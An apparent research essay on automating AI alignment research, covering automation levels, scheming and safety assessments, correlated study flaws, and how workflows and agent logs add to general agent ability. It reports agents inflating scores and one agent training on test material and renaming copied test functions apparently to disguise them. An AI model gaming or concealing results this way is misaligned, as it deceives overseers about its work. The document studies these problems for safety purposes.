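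The machine-learning contests described earlier are a small example of the same pressure, since a prescribed tree search lowered the scores of every model except the weakest. A team that keeps a workflow for safety may have to accept worse results on scored tasks. The pressure to abandon the workflow is probably weaker on tasks without a score, because it is hard to show that the alternative does better.

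### Three levels of automation

Perhaps people could leave the process to AI and test what comes out. Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024), in *Automation collapse*, argue that this saves less human work than it seems to. They imagine an AI system helping to develop a training method that produces safe and capable models, at one of three levels of automation:

| Level | Who writes the method | What people check |
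|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, with AI filling in details | That the details cannot make the method unsafe |
| 2 | AI | The results of experiments on the models it produces |
| 3 | AI | The results, the method itself and the reasoning behind it |

At level 2, a controller agent does the research in an environment where it can train models and collect data, and an evaluation procedure tests the results. Anthropic's agents of April and August 2026 fit this description fairly well.

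Good test results show only how a model behaved in the tests. To trust it elsewhere as much as they would trust a well-understood human-written method, people need to either study what the controller did and why its method should work, which is level 3, or argue that the controller, environment and evaluation together would catch an unsafe model, whatever details the AI supplies. If they argue the latter, they have written the overall safety method themselves and left the details to AI, which is level 1. The "collapse" in the title refers to this reduction to level 3 or level 1.

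The collapse is not necessarily bad, because automation could still make the work much faster. But the scheme needs the same safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough) as a method people developed without automation. For example, a team might trust its metrics because the agent optimises them only lightly. Irving and colleagues say the team must still explain why that is enough. This matters because no practical limit on submissions prevented inflated scores in Anthropic's April study.

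A safety case would also have to address known difficulties in supervising AI. Models already exceed their supervisors' knowledge of some subjects, so people may be unable to check even the early steps. A model might detect that an argument contains a flaw without being able to show a person where it is. People may also make the same mistake however often a question is rephrased. And a long series of actions can be harmful even if each one looks safe, so approving every stage of a workflow does not establish that the whole workflow is safe.

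Level 3 avoids the collapse but demands a lot of the reviewers. One example is a honeypot, a situation built to tempt a misaligned model into revealing itself. A controller could try thousands of rewordings of a harmless prompt until one makes a mostly well-behaved model misbehave. The result would look like natural misbehaviour, although the wording might almost never come up in practice. To dismiss the result, a reviewer would need to know how the controller found that wording. A commenter on the post suspected that level 3 collapses too, because people need some reason to believe they can recognise a sound AI-written argument. This is a fair objection, so reading the agent's reasoning is a safeguard only if somebody has tested whether the reviewers can judge it correctly.

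### Asking whether less automation would do

If a team can explain why a heavily automated scheme is safe, the same explanation might support a more constrained scheme. Irving and colleagues see several advantages in looking for the constrained version. People would have fewer possible actions to analyse and could contain the controller more easily. Weaker models might be good enough, so the team could start earlier, with models that are less likely to be misaligned. Running costs might also fall.

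In their example, a controller agent invents and tunes its own honeypots. A more constrained alternative is to train an attacker model that rewrites situations until a second model misbehaves. The attacker may be very good at this, but it does one job inside a procedure that people designed.

When a commenter asked what "less automation" meant, Irving answered that he mainly meant putting tighter bounds on the controller's actions, with people defining more of the structure. He claimed only that this is "worth searching for", not that it is always possible. He added that the idea is hard to test now because nobody has a well-developed argument that people can recognise correct automated safety work.

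Limiting which actions an agent can take is different from fixing their order. The August loop fixes the order of the work but lets agents use almost any training method. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early Claude Opus 4.8 was closer to Irving's proposal, because the agent could change only the training data and its solution was a set of examples that a person could read. Sonnet 5 still did well, but a limit on training methods seemed to eliminate most of the agents' progress on sycophancy. Constraints may therefore reduce performance much more on some problems than on others.

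### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Irving and colleagues examine how well people could check the agents' research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. This produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

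Human researchers also make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find. Besides the training pressure towards errors that reviewers miss, which came up earlier, they list these:

- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which tells the model under test what is going on. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
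- **Volume.** Agents produce more work than people can read carefully, and reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.
- **Shared origins.** Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistake in many studies.
- **Arguments that people cannot follow.** The solution for a superhuman system might depend on concepts that no reviewer understands.

Errors could spread further once agents also design the metrics, because a hidden flaw in a metric would affect every later study that optimises it.

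Most sciences eventually correct such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but the field gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because a company could deploy a dangerous model after a mistaken safety assessment. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls tasks like this assessment "unsafe to verify". By contrast, a capabilities researcher can usually run the new model and see whether it works.

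This argument is about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how well experts judge one fuzzy task. AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. Keeping only pairs with clearly different scores raised it to 77%.

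The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of those 92 clear pairs. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and most models were hard to distinguish from chance. It would therefore be premature to replace a human checkpoint with a model for this task. But one expert's approval is weak evidence that a proposal is good. Baig and colleagues suggest that a checkpoint works better if two people argue about the proposal first, although they could agree and still be wrong.

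Most of these problems would affect workflows as well as agents, because both use the same models. A script that gives every file a neutral name would prevent the leak in the example, but only if somebody had thought to write it. The clearest advantage of a workflow is that it can limit how much work reaches reviewers, but a team could set the same limit for agents.

### Where decomposition stops helping

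Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Many of these methods split a hard question into easier ones, and people check the easier answers and combine them. Dividing a research project into stages relies on the same assumption that a hard problem can be split this way, so two limits that Bowkis and colleagues identify are directly relevant to research workflows.

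One limit of decomposition is that some of the smaller questions still need judgement. A reviewer assessing whether a new agent is scheming might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is. Experts could disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. Decomposition still helps if the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

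The other limit arises when people combine the answers. In debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, the parts form a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if each step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and many of them may depend on the same assumption, so the combined estimate can be far too confident even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

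### Ten reassuring studies

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Ten studies test whether a model is safe. Each has a 0.8 chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is not. One reassuring result is therefore twice as likely from a safe model. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the evidence favours safety by

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

Someone who began with even odds would now be 99.9% confident that the model is safe.

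Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all ten reassuring whatever the truth. They might all assume, for example, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The odds become

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.197 / 0.100 ≈ 2 to 1

The same person should be only 66% confident. Even a 1% chance of the flaw would reduce the odds to about 12 to 1.

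Further reassuring studies of the same kind weaken the evidence for safety. With the 10% chance of a flaw, the odds that the model is safe are 3.8 to 1 after four studies that are all reassuring, 2 to 1 after ten, and 1.1 to 1 after twenty. A safe model would pass all ten sound studies only about 11% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the studies could not have given a worrying result. Starting from even odds that the model is safe, ten reassuring results raise the probability of the flaw from 10% to about 67%. Nine reassuring results and one worrying one would give much higher odds of safety, 171 to 1, because in this example the worrying result rules out the flaw.

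The team could check the same ten studies by running them on a model that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. If the studies work, at least one will almost certainly give a worrying result, so ten reassuring results would reveal the flaw. This check would miss a flaw that appears only with the new model, perhaps because that model is better at recognising tests. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a new ability of this kind could make many earlier studies fail together.

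Using different methods also helps. The next figures assume that each method has its own 10% chance of a flaw and that these chances are independent:

| Ten reassuring studies | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|
| One method | 2 to 1 |
| Two methods, five studies each | 13 to 1 |
| Five methods, two studies each | 163 to 1 |

Neither design provides this variety by default. A workflow that runs one template ten times produces ten studies with the same possible flaw. Free agents also tend to converge on one family of methods, as Anthropic's did in August. A program could assign a different method to each study and leave the agent free to carry it out, much as the vague starting directions did in April. But this works only against shared flaws that somebody has foreseen. If every method relies on the same mistaken idea about how models learn, the studies will still share a flaw.

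Someone still has to combine the results, and fixed steps do little to make that easier. A team could have an agent pick a few key studies for people to read, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically write a few new studies that capture what a large body of work has found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, which would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to track, although an accurate summary of mistaken research would reproduce its mistakes.

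### Benchmarks in place of judgement

Some alignment research may not need this kind of judgement. Chen and colleagues answer Bowkis's team by pointing out that, in their August study, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. This is a good answer for the narrow claim that a training method lowers a measured rate of deception. Reviewers do not have to be convinced by the agent's argument, because a program tests the model.

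People still had to choose the benchmarks, and the agents could score well on a poor one without making the model safer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are only proxies for what a deployed model will do. They add that new or rare failures may have no benchmark at all, and that some may appear only during days of agentic work, which makes each test slow. Benchmarks therefore reduce the number of fuzzy judgements, but people must still judge how far a better score reflects greater safety, which is the judgement that matters most for deployment.

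Carlsmith offers a more general reply, which separates research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A quantitative measure improves | Reducing the rate of sycophancy |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code causes wider misalignment |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Identifying threats that nobody can yet test |

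Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can't check it through experiments or mathematics, however much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it would not count because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last for generations. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, which covers the first two rows of the table, and more worried about automating conceptual research.

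Carlsmith also thinks that success with experiments could make conceptual work easier to automate. Researchers could keep a recent result in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach it with the model's help. Many experiments like this would show which oversight methods work before anyone relied on them for questions without a known answer. This assumes that a method that works in string theory will also work for judging threats from future AI, where nobody can test it as directly.

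Carlsmith and Bowkis's team agree that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. They differ more about the earlier work. Carlsmith expects that people can evaluate most of the research needed to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best humans. Bowkis's team stresses that tasks that seem clear can still require judgement. For instance, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

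If Carlsmith is right, the case for prescribed steps is weak for much of the work available now. Where experiments give reliable feedback, an agent can choose its own steps and a separate program can test the result. Conceptual work needs closer human involvement, but nobody knows the correct sequence of steps for finding an overlooked threat, so people can contribute more by questioning the agent's argument than by prescribing its steps.

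Irving has since moved towards combining heavy automation with a second kind of check, mathematical theory. Resolution, a nonprofit he and colleagues announced in 2026, aims to use theory alongside experiments to screen out false progress in automated research. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", though they expect their proofs to cover only simplified cases. In terms of the ten studies, a proof and an experiment are less likely to share a flaw than two experiments of the same kind.

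In Resolution's first systems, people and models will build up the research together, in a way that is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent than to a long unattended run. People with good research judgement will guide the work, and models from different families will check one another. The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming.

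## What each design adds to general agent ability

Limits on an agent's actions last only as long as the run. A project may also leave behind code, logs and trained models that people can use for other work. These can add to general agentic uplift, which alignment research can produce in four ways:

| Source of uplift | How it works | What a fixed workflow changes |
|---|---|---|
| The running system | The scaffold lets the model do more than it could in a plain loop | Confines the model to one kind of task |
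| Reusable code | Other people run the scaffold on their own tasks | Leaves less to reuse, though search procedures and tools still carry over |
| Logs | Developers train later agents on records of the work | Records answers to single steps, with few examples of choosing the next one |
| Trained skills | Developers train the model itself to do the research | Trains single steps, which may or may not help the model act as an agent |

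Testing one model with and without a scaffold measures only what the scaffold adds. It doesn't measure any gain from logs or training, because the model stays the same.

### Models that are already agents

Developers now train most leading models to work as agents before anyone builds a research system around them. A workflow limits which of the model's agent abilities a project uses, but it does not remove any. For example, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard for repairing real software bugs, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% with Mini-SWE-Agent, which gives the model only a command line. Even if one team confined Opus 4.8 to a workflow for sycophancy experiments, anyone else with access to the model could still run it with Mini-SWE-Agent and repair the same share of bugs.

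The scaffold of a plain-loop agent adds no ability either, because the plain loop is the baseline. More elaborate scaffolds did not raise scores on this leaderboard. Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex, compared with 82.6% in Mini-SWE-Agent. The models may have reasoned less in Claude Code and Codex, where runs took only about two minutes per bug, compared with seven to nine in Mini-SWE-Agent. But these results show no sign that the extra code gives a strong model new abilities.

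With such models, the uplift from a research project therefore depends largely on its logs and on any further training. A workflow could make more difference with a model not trained as an agent, because it could let the team do its research without a capable agent. Software repair is a useful test of this because researchers have tried both designs on the same bugs.

### Repairing software in fixed steps

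SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A system gets the report and the code, and has to write a patch that passes the project's tests. *Agentless* (2024) describes a workflow for this kind of task that deliberately gives the model no tools and no say in the plan:

1. Localization: the model names the files most likely to contain the bug, then the functions, then the lines.
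2. Repair: the model reads the report and the suspect code, and writes several candidate patches.
3. Validation: a program runs tests on the candidates and selects one.

At the time, Agentless scored higher than any other open-source system on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and cost little to run. Its main weakness is that it cannot return to an earlier step. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that if none of the patches passes validation, Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis of the bug.

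With this workflow, models that were not built as agents repaired nearly half the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 model trained mainly for long written reasoning, repaired 49.2%, and OpenAI's o1 repaired 48.9%. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures but lists no agent-scaffold score for either model, so the figures do not show whether the workflow did better than a plain loop would have.

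Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well in the fixed workflow, where it repaired 50.8% of the bugs, as it did as an agent in a scaffold called SWE-Agent, where it repaired 49.0%. The workflow generated 40 patches and 40 tests for each bug, while the agent had one attempt.

### Training a model for the workflow

Yang's team, mostly from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then trained a model specifically for this kind of workflow. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which had only been through pretraining, and trained it in three stages:

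1. Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, used about 150 billion tokens of data, mostly about bug fixes on GitHub.
2. A "cold start" taught the model to reason at length, using examples of DeepSeek-R1 working through the steps of the workflow.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only when a patch passed the project's tests, or when a test it wrote correctly detected the bug.

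The finished model, Kimi-Dev, writes both the patches and the tests. For each bug, a program runs every patch against every usable test and calculates

score = (failing tests that the patch fixes / all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass / all passing tests)

Suppose 10 tests fail and 30 pass before any repair. A patch that fixes 8 of the failing tests and breaks nothing scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. A patch that fixes all 10 but breaks 9 of the 30 that passed scores 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so the program selects the first patch.

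Kimi-Dev repaired 60.4% of the bugs, the best result for a workflow at the time. With one patch and one test per bug, it repaired 48.0%, so about 12 points came from making many attempts and testing them against one another. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a later model trained for this kind of workflow, using a simplified version of Agentless so that the model can devote more of its reasoning to the repair.

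### Turning the workflow model into an agent

Yang and colleagues next fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing bugs as an agent. Another team had already published these records. This kind of fine-tuning took at most two hours. Kimi-Dev could then repair 48.6% of the bugs in a single attempt as an agent, about the same as the 48.0% it repaired in the workflow with one patch and one test.

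The agent's freedom helped more when it made several attempts at each bug. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 74.0% of the bugs, while the workflow needed 30 attempts per bug to reach 73.8%.

A bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows why. A missing line in a distant part of the code had given certain objects an attribute they should not have had. The workflow chose which file to edit before it ran anything, and it chose the wrong one in all 40 attempts. As an agent, Kimi-Dev tried a fix, ran a script to check it and saw that the bug was still there. It then inspected the related classes one by one until it found the missing line.

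It could be hard to keep a model confined to a workflow, because anyone who obtains its weights may be able to make it an agent by briefly training it on public logs.

### Agent-like data in the workflow training

Yang and colleagues conclude that workflow training teaches a model skills that carry over to agents, such as locating and fixing bugs. But Kimi-Dev's mid-training data already contained agent-like behaviour. About 10 billion tokens came from simulated sessions in which a model opened files, searched the code and made edits, though it could not run anything. The team also inserted lines in which the simulated agent noted that a file did not need changing. They used this material four times, so it made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens (27%). Another 20 billion tokens showed successive code changes by human programmers, each with a message explaining it, which resembles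 an agent alternating between reasoning and action.

The team did not train a version without the simulated sessions, but they did fine-tune four versions of the model on the same agent records: the original Qwen model and the model after each of the three training stages. With all 5,016 records, the original reaches 38.0%, according to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a later project that used the same Qwen model. Yang's chart shows about 46% for the mid-trained version, and the finished Kimi-Dev reached 48.6%. Mid-training, the stage that included the simulated sessions, therefore accounts for about 8 of the 10.6 points gained. The cold start and reinforcement learning, which used only workflow steps, together added less than 3 points.

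Those two stages mattered more when agent records were scarce. With no records or a single training update, the mid-trained model performed worse than the versions that had also been through the cold start, but it caught up after about 200 records. The finished Kimi-Dev needed only 100 records to match the original Qwen model trained on all 5,016.

Yang's team also checked how often each agent's first fix was correct, before it had rerun any tests. Over three runs of the 500 bugs, this happened 484 times for the original model and 605 times for Kimi-Dev. Later testing and revision added 94 successes for the original and 113 for Kimi-Dev. Of Kimi-Dev's 140 extra successes, 121 therefore came from better first fixes and 19 from later testing and revision. The split is approximate because a model identified the moment of the first fix in each log. This split suggests that the training mostly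 made Kimi-Dev better at repairing software and improved its ability to direct its own work less. Kimi-Dev did benefit from longer sessions, however, and continued to gain after 70 turns, while the original model gained little after 50.

### How much the logs matter

The *daVinci-Dev* project tried training its model to work as an agent from the start. Most of its mid-training data was GitHub changes rearranged into the order an agent would work in: the bug report, the relevant files, then the edits. The rest came from about 74,000 sessions in which the model GLM-4.6 repaired software as an agent, with real tests and error messages. The mid-training data totaled 73.1 billion tokens, less than half of Kimi-Dev's.

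The best model repaired 58.5% of the bugs, almost ten points more than Kimi-Dev as an agent. However, the two models also differed in the agent records used for fine-tuning. The project tested several combinations on models of the same size:

| Training before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 5,016 Claude sessions | Fine-tuned on 18,500 successful GLM-4.6 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 38.0% | 56.6% |
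| Kimi-Dev, mid-training only | about 46% | Not tested |
| Kimi-Dev, all stages | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| daVinci-Dev, GitHub changes only | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| daVinci-Dev, GitHub changes and agent sessions | Not tested | 58.5% |

With the same Claude sessions, the mid-trained versions of Kimi-Dev and daVinci-Dev perform about equally well. Arranging the data for agents therefore greatly reduced the amount of mid-training needed but did not clearly produce a better agent.

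The fine-tuning records made a much larger difference. Replacing the Claude sessions with the GLM-4.6 sessions raised the score of the model that had no mid-training by 18.6 points. The GLM-4.6 set had about six times as many tokens and used real bugs rather than synthetic ones, so both quantity and quality may have helped. With the GLM-4.6 sessions, all of Kimi-Dev's earlier training made no difference.

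This suggests that logs of successful agents do more to improve general agent ability than first teaching a model a workflow. Publishing thousands of successful agent sessions could help many developers, including those whose models have had no research training. Training a model on single research steps may add only a little to what others could get from good agent logs. Both projects tested only one family of base models and mainly one kind of task, so the relative value of logs and workflow training could differ for alignment research.

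### Current scores on software repair

Free agents have since overtaken all of these results. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% in September 2026, again with only a command line. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 96.4% for 10 cents per bug. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum. OpenAI had dropped it in February because, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it was increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or solutions in training. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

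A team that chose a non-agent model today to limit uplift would therefore probably give up a lot of usefulness. DeepSeek-R1's 49.2% was competitive with the agents of its time but is about half of what a current agent achieves. The choice would also do little to keep capabilities from others, because capable agents are already cheap and widely available.

### The same kind of agent, aimed at capabilities

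*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents work much like that of Anthropic's August agents, but the aim is to make models more capable. Each agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained, and must raise the model's score on one benchmark. It has web access and ten hours on one GPU, gets no starting code, and chooses its own methods. The test covers four models and seven benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

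Rank and colleagues combine the seven benchmarks using weights:

weight of a benchmark ∝ 1 / (score of the developer's version − score of the untrained model)

The developer's version is the one that the company or group behind the small model trained to follow instructions. With these weights, closing half of the gap counts equally on every benchmark, however large the gap is. The overall score can therefore be converted into the average share of the gap closed, much like the measure in the August study:

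| Agent | Overall score | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 60% |
| None (developers' versions) | 51.1 | 100% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from a revised version of the benchmark, so the comparison with the older models is approximate. Some of the early progress was also easy. Adding a few examples to the prompt brought the untrained models to 18.1, because their answers had often been correct but in the wrong format. Opus 4.8 has passed the score of about 30 that Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach mainly by correcting the format, before needing more advanced methods.

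Agents can already beat a model's developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent only had to improve that one benchmark, while Google was training a model for general use.

Some agents also cheated in familiar ways. A model that checked the runs flagged Opus 4.6 for training on test material in 12 of 84. In one case, the agent added a suffix to the names of copied test functions, apparently to disguise them.

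The scaffold mattered much more for one model than for another. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7, barely above the untrained models, in the open-source OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17 in both Claude Code and OpenCode. The uplift from publishing a scaffold could therefore depend heavily on which model people use.

Alignment research overlaps with capabilities research, which makes it hard to keep the uplift low. A system that is good at finding training data to reduce deception will probably be good at finding training data to improve mathematics, because most of the work is the same. Someone could reuse much of the code that Anthropic released by replacing the alignment benchmarks with capability benchmarks. A fixed sequence of training experiments would be just as easy to redirect. It might help less than an open-ended agent with booking travel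 or repairing software, but capabilities research is one of the uses that matter most for safety.

### From logs to a trained skill

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used agent logs to teach a smaller model this kind of research. They converted published datasets into 281 training tasks, then had stronger models attempt them as agents. Each agent had to improve a small model's score on one task. They kept only the sessions that followed good practice and ended with a real improvement.

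Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 324 remaining sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. The number of test settings in which the Qwen model completed at least one valid training run rose from 15 of 28 to all 28.

Human-written structure helped produce these logs. The team added instructions to the scaffold telling agents to examine failures before changing the recipe, and to check settings that often caused trouble. In samples of 100 sessions, the number that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3. The share of sessions worth keeping rose from 42% to 56%. The team removed these instructions for the final test, so the trained agent could benefit from them only through what it had learned in training.

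Selecting good logs made a large difference. On a shorter version of PostTrainBench, the Qwen model scored 53.3 after training on sessions filtered by both the agents' behaviour and their results, 30.7 with only the behaviour filter, and 26.1 with only the results filter. Logs from outcome-gradable alignment research would be easy to filter by result because every attempt already has a score.

About 15% of the 281 tasks concerned safety, but none of the seven PostTrainBench benchmarks does. Sessions on safety tasks may therefore have contributed to the improvement in capabilities research, but Gao, Yu and colleagues did not test the effect of those sessions separately.

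Workflow logs can also be used to train models, just as DeepSeek-R1's answers were used to train Kimi-Dev. But these logs are probably less useful for training agents, because they contain few decisions about what to do next. A team running open-ended agents could avoid much of this boost to general agent ability by keeping its logs private, but outside reviewers would then need confidential access to check the work.

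### Measuring both effects together

None of these studies measures both a system's usefulness for alignment and its contribution to general agent ability. Anthropic's studies measure progress on alignment problems, while PostTrainBench measures progress on capabilities. Rank and colleagues suggest testing whether agents follow safety constraints while doing this work, which would show how far people can trust them but not how useful they are for alignment.

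*daVinci-Dev* tested whether its training helped with other kinds of tasks. After mid-training on software repair, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, but only 1.6 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The skills seem to have transferred much better to related work than to distant subjects. However, both tests require a single answer, so they provide little evidence about long, self-directed tasks.

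A joint test could run one model in the August loop, a plain loop and a stricter workflow, with equal budgets. Each system would work on the ten alignment failures, PostTrainBench and unrelated tasks such as web research. Testers would need to report PostTrainBench results separately, because a system could add little to general agent ability and still speed up capabilities research.

Measuring the effect of logs would take a second experiment. Researchers could collect equal numbers of workflow logs and agent logs from the same alignment project, fine-tune a separate copy of a small model on each set, and test the copies on the unrelated tasks. The project would probably not need to be especially large, since 324 sessions were enough for the Qwen model.
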